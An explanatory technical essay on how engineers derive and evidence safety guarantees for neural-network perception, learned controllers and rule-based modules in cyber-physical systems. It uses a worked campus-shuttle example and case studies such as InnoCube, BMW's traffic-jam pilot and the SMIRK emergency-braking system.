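# Safety guarantees for learned perception, learned control and symbolic components in cyber-physical systems

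## The three kinds of AI component and what a safety guarantee is

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world in a continuous loop. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones, factory robots and satellites that control their own orientation. For decades engineers have used control theory and formal verification to argue that such systems are safe. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design against a stated requirement. Both methods work best when people have written down what every part of the software does. Many newer systems contain neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data, so nobody has written such a description for them. What engineers can show about the safety of the whole system then depends heavily on which job the network does.

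### Sense, interpret, decide, act

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) starts from the sense-plan-act loop and illustrates it with automated emergency braking in a car. Sensors sample the road, and a perception stage turns the readings into a model of the positions, bounding boxes and motion of nearby cars and cyclists. A deliberation stage uses that model to choose a plan, and an execution stage turns the plan into exact commands for the brakes. The car slows, which changes the next sensor readings.

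Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop as four equations that repeat at every time step t:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control policy: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

Here s is the true state of the system, such as its position and speed, and e is the current conditions, such as light and weather, which vary randomly with a distribution that isn't known exactly. The observation o might be a camera image, ŝ is the software's estimate of the state, and u is the control action. The function f is the plant model, the equations that describe how the physical system moves in response to u.

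The policy π receives the estimate ŝ, not the true state s. When the estimate is wrong, the policy chooses an action for the wrong state, and the vehicle takes its next image from a place it would not otherwise have reached. An error at one step therefore changes the inputs at all later steps, so accuracy on a fixed set of images is weak evidence of how a moving vehicle will behave. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information and uncertainty can get lost at each boundary in the chain from sensor to action, so a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

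Peper and colleagues treat g and h as black boxes and π and f as known. This division is convenient but somewhat optimistic about the control side, since few operators know the friction of a wet road very well.

### Three kinds of component

Learned perception is a trained model that turns raw sensor data into facts about the surroundings, such as the distance to a person. It takes the place of h. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large working example, a Sensor Fusion Encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar input over time. It outputs objects, their meaning for the driving task, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that other networks can use but people cannot readily interpret. It is hard to prove anything about such a component because it lacks a specification. No formula defines which arrays of pixels contain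 a pedestrian, so there is nothing to formally verify the network against. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists this among the main limits of formal verification, along with the difficulty of scaling it to large models. Engineers instead measure error rates on labelled data.

Learned control is a trained model that turns an estimate of the system's state into an action, such as brake force. It fills the role of π. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes one flown on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. The team trained a network entirely in simulation to turn the satellite to a commanded orientation. Once a second, the network receives the orientation error, the rotation rates and the speeds of the reaction wheels (spinning masses that turn the satellite as they speed up or slow down) and outputs three torque commands. On the first run in orbit,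 on 30 October 2025, the satellite came within one degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds.

A learned controller's inputs are a short list of physical quantities with known ranges, so an analyst can at least ask whether a property holds for every value in those ranges, which is hopeless for camera images. The network still adds work to the safety proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a textbook car whose hand-written controller has a safety proof and replaces that controller with a neural network. The property to prove stays the same, but proving it now also requires reasoning about the network.

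A symbolic component is a module that reasons over explicit rules, logic or a searchable model, such as a right-of-way rule set or a planner. It is also part of π. Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, has one for pedestrian crossings, described in its documentation page *Crosswalk*. The module computes how long the vehicle and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. In the example settings, the vehicle goes first if its time plus 4 seconds is shorter than the pedestrian's. It also plans no stop if the pedestrian's time plus 13 seconds is shorter than its own, because the pedestrian will have passed well before it arrives. In all other cases, it plans a stop.

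Anyone can read that rule, and a tool can check it for every pair of times, but both times come from perception. The documentation warns that the perception software sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which makes the vehicle brake suddenly. It offers a setting that makes the module ignore newly appeared stationary objects at crossings with traffic lights. The setting prevents these false stops, but it would also make the module ignore a real person standing still whom the cameras detected late. An engineer could not learn how often that happens by inspecting the rule alone.

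Perception, control and rules are roles in the loop, and one trained model can fill several. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recounts how the industry began with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and how the company has since merged such modules into fewer, larger models. Waymo's 2025 account describes an encoder feeding a decoder that predicts the behavior of other road users and generates the vehicle's own path. Between the two, Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements, and an independent onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer looks symbolic from its description, but the company calls it AI-based and builds it partly with reinforcement learning, so classifying it as "rules" would wrongly suggest that it comes with a proof.

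From here on, the running example is a simpler, invented one. A campus shuttle drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) among people on foot, and the harm to avoid is hitting one of them. A camera network estimates the distance to the nearest person. A learned braking controller turns that distance and the shuttle's speed into brake force. A rule module switches the shuttle between stopping, yielding and resuming, much as in Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, where the vehicle stops once for a person on the crossing, waits a few seconds, checks that its path is clear and drives on. The rule module and the braking controller both depend on the camera network's estimate. At 10 m/s, each metre of overestimated distance leaves a tenth of a second less for braking. The setting is plausible, since TIER IV (2024) announced that an Autoware-based bus in Shiojiri, Japan, had been certified to drive itself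 at up to 35 km/h on public roads it shares with pedestrians.

### Three forms of guarantee

A safety guarantee is a checkable statement that a system or component avoids a stated harm under stated assumptions. For example, "From any distance of at least D metres and any speed up to 10 m/s, the shuttle stops before it reaches the person" is a guarantee once D is fixed. "The shuttle is safe" is too vague to be one, because no observation would settle whether it is true. Guarantees vary in strength, and much confusion in safety arguments arises when readers take a guarantee to be stronger or weaker than the writer meant.

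A set-based guarantee holds for every state in a defined set, with no exceptions or failure rate. Rueß and Burton give the standard form. Let S be the set of states from which the car can still avoid an accident, and EB the effect of emergency braking. The claim to verify is EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in S leads to a state in S. If this is true, the car stays in S for as long as it brakes. The guarantee does not cover states outside S, and it depends on the equations of motion and on the software knowing which state the car is in. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes how a controller that keeps a safe following distance with perfect perception can fail to do so when a learned estimator supplies the distance, because the estimator's errors can grow in rain and fog.

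A probabilistic guarantee holds with a stated probability, and a careful one contains two probabilities. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend this form:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over trips (Ω), of which at least a share 1 − α are safe. The outer probability is over the collection of test data (D), since an unlucky sample can make a poor system look good. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, in at least 95% of repetitions the developers' procedure would yield a true claim that at least 999 in 1,000 trips are safe. People often leave out the 95% when they quote such claims. This kind of guarantee suits learned perception, where measured errors are the only evidence available, and statistical methods can determine how much data is needed. It allows some failures by design, and it assumes that future trips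 resemble those in the data. Peper and colleagues quantify this assumption by computing the probability that a new environment still fits the model they built in the old one, and they attach that probability to the safety claim.

A monitored guarantee is true only while a condition that the system checks during operation holds. The InnoCube satellite ran a rule-based "Safety Cage" in parallel with its neural controller. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, or a wheel passed its speed limit, the cage switched the controller off and left the satellite idle. This worked as a safety measure because of two features particular to InnoCube. Its instruments measure rotation and wheel speed directly, and it can tumble idle without danger because solar panels on every long side keep it charged.

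The shuttle has neither advantage. It cannot compare its estimated distance with the true one while it is running. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of ground truth as a general weakness of run-time monitoring. And if the controller is switched off at 10 m/s, the shuttle keeps moving. Its monitor therefore needs to measure something other than the error in the estimated distance, and the shuttle needs a way to brake that still works after the controller is switched off.

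One safety argument can use all three forms. The braking controller might have a set-based guarantee that holds as long as the error in the distance estimate stays within some bound. The camera network might keep the error within that bound with a stated probability in dry weather, and a rain sensor might detect when the weather is not dry. The safety claim for the whole shuttle is then probabilistic and conditional on the rain sensor, even if the proof for the controller is rigorous.

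### From the model to the real system

Proofs and calculations concern models. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) puts it plainly: a safety proof for a mathematical model implies the safety of the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate. Li and colleagues turn this into a scheme. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, proved on a model, from an operational guarantee G, which concerns the real system in its real surroundings. An assumption A, a condition that must hold in the real world for the guarantee to apply there, connects the two:

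(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Here m is the model, x is the material that went into the design, such as training data and calibration logs, w is the real system, e is the environment it meets in use, and u is all four together. In words, if the model satisfies the guarantee and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the guarantee.

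For the shuttle, m includes an equation for how quickly the brakes slow the vehicle, and x includes the images on which engineers measured the camera network's errors. The real shuttle with its worn tyres is w, and a wet November evening is part of e. The assumptions include that the real brakes work at least as well as the equation predicts, and that the evening's images come from the same distribution as those in x. Li and colleagues use the second assumption, the absence of distribution shift, as their own example because it involves m, x, w and e. Analysing m alone cannot confirm it, so someone has to check the conditions on the campus.

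Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but the formula works only if the assumptions in A are together sufficient. A system can also succeed when one of them fails. InnoCube's reaction wheels sometimes ignored commands for up to 20 seconds after power-up, which the simulation had left out, and the satellite still reached its target. A broken assumption therefore removes the reason to believe G but does not make G false. An unlisted assumption is more dangerous, because the formula then still appears to establish G.

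Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on run-time assurance) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more tags, 637 in all. Assumptions about modelling made up 53.8% of the tags, external constraints such as other road users and faults 19.0%, and physical matters such as actuator limits and starting conditions 18.7%. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5%, or about 54 tags. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues point to a better example in Yang and Ozay's work on control with missing measurements, which states exactly how many readings in any window of a given length can be missing before the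 safety proof no longer holds.

The 8.5% is a share of tags in published papers, so it cannot show what companies write in their internal safety documents. Li and colleagues left out human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, and dropped papers without an obvious guarantee. They concede that their keywords probably favoured modelling and verification over perception, and that the broad "system abstraction" tag, the largest at 35.5%, may include assumptions that belonged under sensing. Page limits may also have led some papers to leave out assumptions. The survey doesn't cover work from 2025 and 2026, some of which, including that of Peper and colleagues, directly addresses the perception gap. It still supports a fairly modest conclusion, that anyone reviewing a proof about a vehicle that uses a neural network for perception has most reason to ask for the condition on the network,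 because the paper may well not state it.

A safety guarantee belongs in a safety case, which Rueß and Burton describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application and operating environment. Safety cases took hold in high-hazard industries, and in Britain Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended them for every offshore installation. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* describes how they later spread under the name "assurance cases", at a time when regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration were unhappy with how often manufacturers had to recall products whose development process had passed an assessment.

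## Deciding what each component must be shown to do

The top claim of the shuttle's safety case is about people, while the evidence is about a camera network, a braking controller and a rule module. To connect the two, engineers name the harm, set a tolerable rate for it, trace which component errors lead to it, and write a checkable requirement for each component. The first two steps are much the same for any dangerous machine, but learned components make the last two harder.

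### From a hazard to a tolerable rate

A hazard analysis pairs a situation with a behaviour that would be dangerous in it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. The analysis leaves out causes at this stage, because a missed detection, a software bug and a forgotten requirement can all stop the car from braking and lead to the same collision. It also leaves out rain, because rain makes a late reaction more likely without changing its consequences. Leaving out such factors keeps the list of situations short enough to work through.

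*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the shuttle's situation. A car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The dangerous behaviour is to stay in the lane at a speed that leaves no room to brake, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. On the campus, a person is in the shuttle's path or about to enter it. The dangerous behaviours are braking too late, braking too weakly, and setting off again while someone is still in front.

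BMW's tolerable rate comes from a comparison with human drivers: the car must injure fewer people per hour than they do, with a margin. In an illustrative calculation, Werling and colleagues take 150 severe or fatal injuries in 10⁹ hours of manual driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Each situation then gets a share of the budget, which a product converts into a limit on the car's behaviour:

injury rate = rate of the situation × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

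Suppose a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, a car that doesn't react always hits it, and one such crash in ten is fatal. If this situation is allowed to cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car can fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases.

The shuttle's calculation is shorter. Its operator tolerates one collision in a million hours, and the shuttle meets people ten times an hour, so it may hit someone in at most one encounter in ten million, or 10⁻⁷ per encounter. This conservatively assumes that the shuttle would hit the person in every encounter if it didn't brake. On a campus with a hundred encounters an hour, the limit would be 10⁻⁸. The operator has to defend the choice of one collision in a million hours, since it can't be derived by analysis.

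### The shuttle's stopping distance

Half a second passes before the brakes take hold, and at 10 m/s the shuttle covers 5 m in that time. It then slows at 5 m/s², which takes another v²/2a = 10 m:

10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 15 m

The engineers add 1.5 m for camera error and 2 m of clearance to the shuttle's 15 m stopping distance, so braking must start when the estimated distance is 18.5 m. If the camera network overestimates the distance by 1.5 m, the person is 17 m away when braking starts, and the shuttle stops 2 m from them. If the network underestimates the distance, the shuttle brakes early, which annoys passengers but doesn't injure anyone.

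Every number in the sum is an assumption about the world. On a surface that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 17.5 m to stop, but with the full camera error it has only 17 m. Even at the braking rate originally assumed, a person walking towards the shuttle at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 m in the 2.5 seconds the shuttle takes to stop, which is more than the clearance.

The calculation also assumes that the person is visible in time. Someone who steps out from behind a van 12 m ahead gets hit even if every component works as specified. Only a lower speed helps, since at 5 m/s the shuttle stops in 5 m. The hazard analysis therefore produces a requirement that the rule module slow the shuttle beside parked vehicles, which nobody would have found by studying the braking controller. Nolte and colleagues trace their own example back to a specification that left out areas where a person may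 be hidden, and derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled occluded areas.

### Tracing the errors and dividing the budget

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. As *RL-STPA* (2026) summarises it, the analyst identifies losses and hazards, diagrams what controls what and with what feedback, lists unsafe control actions, asks why each might occur, and derives requirements to prevent them. These steps are easy to apply to engineered parts but need reinterpreting for a learned controller.

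The shuttle's unsafe action "no braking when the person is 17 m away" could have several causes. The camera network may have missed the person or overestimated the distance by more than 1.5 m. The controller may have received a good estimate but braked too late or too weakly. The rule module may have switched to "resume" while a person was reported ahead. Worn brakes could also be the cause, with no AI involved.

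All these causes share the 10⁻⁷ failure allowance. If engineers can prove that the controller and the rule module never make their errors, those two need no share. The full 10⁻⁷ is then left for the camera network, the brake hardware and the chance that a proof's assumptions fail. That chance is easy to forget, because a proof seems to imply a failure rate of zero.

Redundancy can loosen the requirement on a single part. To meet the 5 × 10⁻⁷ limit for the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues use separate radar, camera and lidar channels and brake when two of the three signal for it. If the channels' misses were independent, each could miss about 4 cases in 10,000 and the vote would still meet the limit. The shuttle has one camera network, so the network's requirement can be no looser than the target for the whole vehicle.

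### Three requirements in three forms

Taking 10⁻⁷ as the upper limit for the camera network, the shuttle's engineers might write:

- **Camera network:** in all but one in ten million encounters, the network reports the person by the time they are 17 m away, and from then on overestimates their distance by at most 1.5 m.
- **Braking controller:** for every speed up to 10 m/s and every true distance of 17 m or more, if the estimate is at most 1.5 m too long, the shuttle stops at least 2 m from the person.
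- **Rule module:** the module never commands "resume" while the camera network reports a person in the path.

Nobody can write down which pixels are a person, so the camera requirement describes a result, and it can't demand that result every time. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement that a car detect pedestrians within 50 m with a position error of at most 1 m along the road, and they expect intensive testing always to find violations.

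The controller's requirement is a statement about position and speed, and a tool can try to check it for every value of both, as the section on verifying a learned controller explains. A reviewer can compare the rule module's rules with its requirement line by line. That requirement depends on what the network reports, so the module still meets it if it resumes because the network stops detecting a person who is still there.

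The camera network must keep its error within 1.5 m, and the controller may rely on that bound. If tests show that the network can only keep its error within 3 m, braking has to start at an estimated distance of 20 m, and the engineers must rewrite both requirements.

### Deriving the camera requirement

On real roads, working out what a component must be shown to do takes more than one calculation. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed that safety cases for whole vehicles are about crashes, while those for perception components are about the share of images a network gets right, and that little connects the two. They built a template for the connecting argument.

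Its top claim limits the probability that a perception error causes a crash. The template divides this limit among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. The patterns don't overlap, so their limits add up:

γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

Here γ is the whole budget and γ_res covers crashes that fit no listed pattern. Each γᵢ is the product of limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often those errors end in a crash. Engineers split the error rate by conditions that impair perception, such as rain or crowding, until they reach a measurable error rate per image. The resulting metrics count only the errors that matter for a hazard.

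In the worked example, a car must stop behind a stationary one, using a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. Physics and simulation showed that an interruption in braking becomes dangerous at 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. Salay and colleagues calculated a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ from miss rates measured on the KITTI driving dataset.

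That is numerically close to the shuttle's 10⁻⁷, but it is a probability per tenth of a second of driving. Per encounter with a stopped car, the limit is about 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times looser than the shuttle's target and would permit roughly one crash every 125 hours. The calculation deliberately assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every run of errors that could cause one, so the real rate could be much lower.

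Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the limit on the error rate, although they make up only a few per cent of scenes. Yet the detector missed the car ahead slightly less often in crowded frames (4.5%) than in others (5.2%). The large contribution reflects a shortage of data, since the test set held only 67 crowded frames and the allowance for sampling error more than doubled the measured rate.

The calculation also treats missed frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for a car of unusual appearance, because a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. Pai (2025) runs into the same difficulty in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, with a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a No Entry sign. A fault tree, which traces an unwanted event to combinations of causes, limits the sign detector to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed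 signs per taxi operation. The system confirms a sign once the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. If misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in 12.4% of images and still meet the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

Assuming that misses are independent turns a limit of one failure in 5,000 into a per-image requirement that a fairly ordinary network could meet. Pai acknowledges that the misses aren't independent, since successive images resemble each other, but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirement and that testing must use realistic sequences. This is only partly convincing, because if all twelve images succeeded or failed together, a network that missed 10% of images would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai also keeps the requirement per taxi operation, which is the one to rely on. The shuttle's camera requirement is set per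 encounter for the same reason.

Any such derivation is probably incomplete, so a camera network that meets its derived requirement is good enough only for the hazards that somebody listed. Salay and colleagues give no value for γ_res. They suggest basing it on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, on the assumption that data about human drivers carry over to automated ones. That assumption is weak, because a camera network can miss a person whom any driver would see. The remaining 0.6% is also a share of past crashes, which someone would still have to convert into a rate. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be relied on to identify every hazard, even for a car confined to motorway traffic jams. BMW collects field data during development, keeps monitoring after release, and can switch the function off on particular stretches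 of road. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI safety, presupposes system-level requirements and offers no specific method for connecting them to the performance of an AI component.

### Two common errors

A minimum accuracy score makes a poor safety requirement because it treats errors in opposite directions alike. One such score is mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and avoiding false alarms. If the camera network overestimates the distance to a person by 4 m, the shuttle starts braking 14.5 m away and hits them, whereas a 4 m underestimate only makes it stop early.

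Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that a driving model can become safer while its detection score falls. They retrained a model with an added penalty for failing to cover the side of an object nearest the vehicle. Averaged over ten training runs, its general detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46, while its collision rate on a standard set of recorded drives fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. An engineer choosing by detection score would have rejected the safer version. One reason, given in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), is that a planner needs to know the clearance around an object, which the overlap between predicted and true boxes doesn't measure.

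In an earlier simulation study by Liao's group, the group's own safety-weighted score correlated more strongly with the collision rate (0.925, ignoring sign) than mean average precision did (0.699). Even the better score only helps to rank detectors, and the correlation doesn't establish which score corresponds to 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

The other error is to give every component the same integrity label and assume the evidence for each is equally strong. Car makers grade safety requirements from A to D, and the grade determines how rigorous development must be (see the section on standards). In BMW's simplified example, grade B applies to all three neural sensor channels and to the voter that combines them. The prescribed reviews and tests are good evidence that the voter works, because it is a small piece of fixed logic. When applied to the networks, they limit programming mistakes but don't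 establish how often the networks miss vehicles.

Werling and colleagues avoid this error. They assume that the voter works as specified, and they model each channel's shortfall as a random variable estimated from data. The shared grade follows from a rule in ISO 26262, the main car safety standard. A redundant part may drop to a lower grade only if it could meet the original requirement alone, and no single channel can. Aviation separates the two kinds of evidence more clearly. Pai explains that ordinary software gets a level of development rigour but no failure probability, while hardware gets both. Pai expects regulators to demand both for learned components.

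### Four questions that sort a component

The form of requirement that suits a component depends partly on whether it has a written specification, how large its input space is, and whether there is a model of the physics. Without a specification, there is nothing to prove. The braking controller takes two numbers as input, while a camera image holds millions of pixel values. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that engineers describe with explicit equations from those whose behaviour is implicit in data, to which the established methods of analysis don't directly apply. The braking controller is learned, but an equation describes the motion of the shuttle it brakes.

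**Can failures be detected in operation?** *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites a long-standing demand that functions in vehicles without human supervision measure their own quality while running. Wheel sensors can detect that the shuttle isn't slowing as it should, but no instrument on board detects a person whom the camera network missed.

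What a component must be shown to do depends more on its specification and inputs than on whether it is learned or symbolic. A small trained network that chose between "stop", "yield" and "resume" from reported distances would have a written specification and few inputs, so it could be given almost the same requirement as the rule module, although nobody could check the network by reading it.

| Question | Camera network (learned perception) | Braking controller (learned control) | Rule module (symbolic component) |
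|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification? | No, only labelled examples | Yes, in position and speed | Yes, rule by rule |
| Size of input space? | Millions of pixel values | Two numbers with known ranges | A few reported facts |
| Model of the physics? | None for how people appear in images | Yes, the braking equation | Needed only for timing rules |
| Failures visible in operation? | Rarely, as the true distance is unknown | Mostly, from measured speed | Broken rules yes, false inputs no |

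## Gathering evidence for learned perception

The shuttle's camera network has no written specification to prove it against, so evidence that it meets its requirement has to come from counting its errors. Engineers test the network on people whose true distance they know, and count how often it misses them or places them too far away. This gives an error rate with a margin for chance, which holds only for conditions like those tested. If the network misses nobody in 30,000 encounters on dry summer afternoons, it may do as well on a wet November evening, but the tests give no reason to expect it. Any guarantee for learned perception is therefore statistical and applies within an operating domain, meaning the places, weather, light and traffic for which the engineers designed the system.

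### Defining the domain and the data

The University of York has a method for organising this work, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages:

1. Fix the scope: what the component does, in which system and domain, and which safety requirements fall on it.
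2. Turn those requirements into ones that engineers can test a model against.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen.
6. Put the model into the system, test the whole, and monitor it in use.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument and the evidence for it, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a result is bad. AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the vehicle's hazards and tolerable rates as given, so the hazard analysis has to come first.

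For the shuttle, the scope might read "campus roads, up to 10 m/s, daylight, dry or light rain, people on foot or in wheelchairs". Adding "or at night" would require a new body of test data, while leaving out heavy rain means that something on the shuttle must detect it and end the service. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark, whereas a driverless shuttle would have to stop.

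The second stage produces requirements for performance and for robustness, which is how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector as an example. The detector must detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place real signs within 1.2 m of their true position. The conditions that can vary are rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and how much of it is hidden. With three or four levels each, they give 1,728 combinations.

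Their next step is weaker. They combine the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the listed conditions, and ask developers to justify that threshold against the original three. The shuttle's engineers would do better to keep the requirements separate, because a combined score can rise while the network misses more people.

Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, relevant images come from a camera mounted in the same position as the shuttle's own, and complete data cover the conditions in the domain and their combinations. Accuracy depends mostly on the labels. In a study of eye disease they cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after its developers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had agreed on together. The shuttle's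 labels are distances, so its engineers need a reference instrument far more accurate than the 1.5 m error they want to check. Balance concerns who is in the data. Hawkins and colleagues point to a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male.

The team then divides the data into development, internal test and verification sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data, because if they knew which images a network fails on, they could correct those failures without fixing the general weakness behind them.

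Hawkins and colleagues want verification data chosen to make the model fail, including combinations that are rare in normal driving, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. Such a set helps engineers find failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they happen, because it deliberately overrepresents hard cases. Estimating the error rate requires encounters in the same proportions as on the campus. The shuttle's engineers therefore need both a hard set and a representative one, and should report the results separately.

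### SMIRK, a published example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues took SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, through all six stages and published the code, data and safety case. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within 4 seconds, YOLOv5, a standard neural-network object detector, searches the camera image for a person. A "safety cage" then checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar objects less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images marks the object as unfamiliar. If the object passes this check, the car brakes at full force.

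SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane country road on a clear day, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the safety case has 34 items of evidence and argument. Within 50 m, the detector may miss a person in at most 7% of images. Within 80 m, it may raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of images, and in 99% of five-image sequences it may miss a person no more than once. A 7% miss rate would be far too high for the shuttle, but SMIRK assists a driver who can still brake. Borg and colleagues also treat false alarms as a serious hazard, because a driver can do nothing about a car that suddenly brakes by itself.

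The team used three of the simulator's eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped build the model ran the verification. On 208,884 images, the detector alone missed a person within 50 m in 165 images (0.18%), far below the limit. Its false alarms, at 0.21% of images, were above the limit. Switching on the cage cut false alarms to 0.015% but raised close-range misses to 2,927 images (3.2%).

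Nearly all the added misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. Misses of the worker rose from 54 to 2,600, almost 4% of his images, probably because none of the development figures wore work clothes and the cage rejected him as unfamiliar. All the added misses occurred within 50 m of the car, where braking matters most. The cage had added only 21 misses in the internal tests, which used two other figures, so a team that tested only on its own data would have missed the problem that the separate verification data revealed. Borg and colleagues list three weaknesses (partly visible people, distant children, and the cage's unreliability at close range) but do not list the failure on the worker.

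Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the requirement on sequences. With the cage on, 2.3% of five-image sequences contained two or more misses. They compare this with a limit of 3%, but the requirement as they first wrote it allows only 1%. Without the cage, the detector easily meets the 1% limit but fails the requirement on false alarms, so neither version meets every requirement as written.

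The detector also has trouble with people at the edge of the picture, which is easy to overlook in the totals. It missed the person in 165 (16%) of the 1,031 images in which the person touched the edge. It also missed 165 people within 50 m overall, so probably all the close misses were of people entering or leaving the camera's view. This matters because the shuttle must stop for people who step in from the side.

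Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulated scenes barely vary apart from moving clouds. The objects SMIRK must ignore are plain shapes such as cones and cylinders, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The autoencoder could not tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m. Nobody has systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real car, and the team warns readers never to use SMIRK in one.

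### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose the camera network fails in a fraction p of encounters. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A network with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. By this zero-failure rule, n failure-free encounters support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

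| Failure rate to support | Failure-free encounters needed | One shuttle driving nonstop, ten encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | about 340 years |

The last row of the table gives the shuttle's target. A hundred shuttles would still need more than three years to test to that target, and the engineers could not change the network in that time. If the network fails once in the test, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers then retrain it to remove the failure, they have a new network, and the encounters they collected with the old one are only indirect evidence about the new one.

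The rule applies to each condition separately. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ in both dry weather and light rain, the engineers need 30,000 failure-free encounters in each. If they have only 100 encounters in crowds, they can't support a failure rate below 3% there, even if they see no failures.

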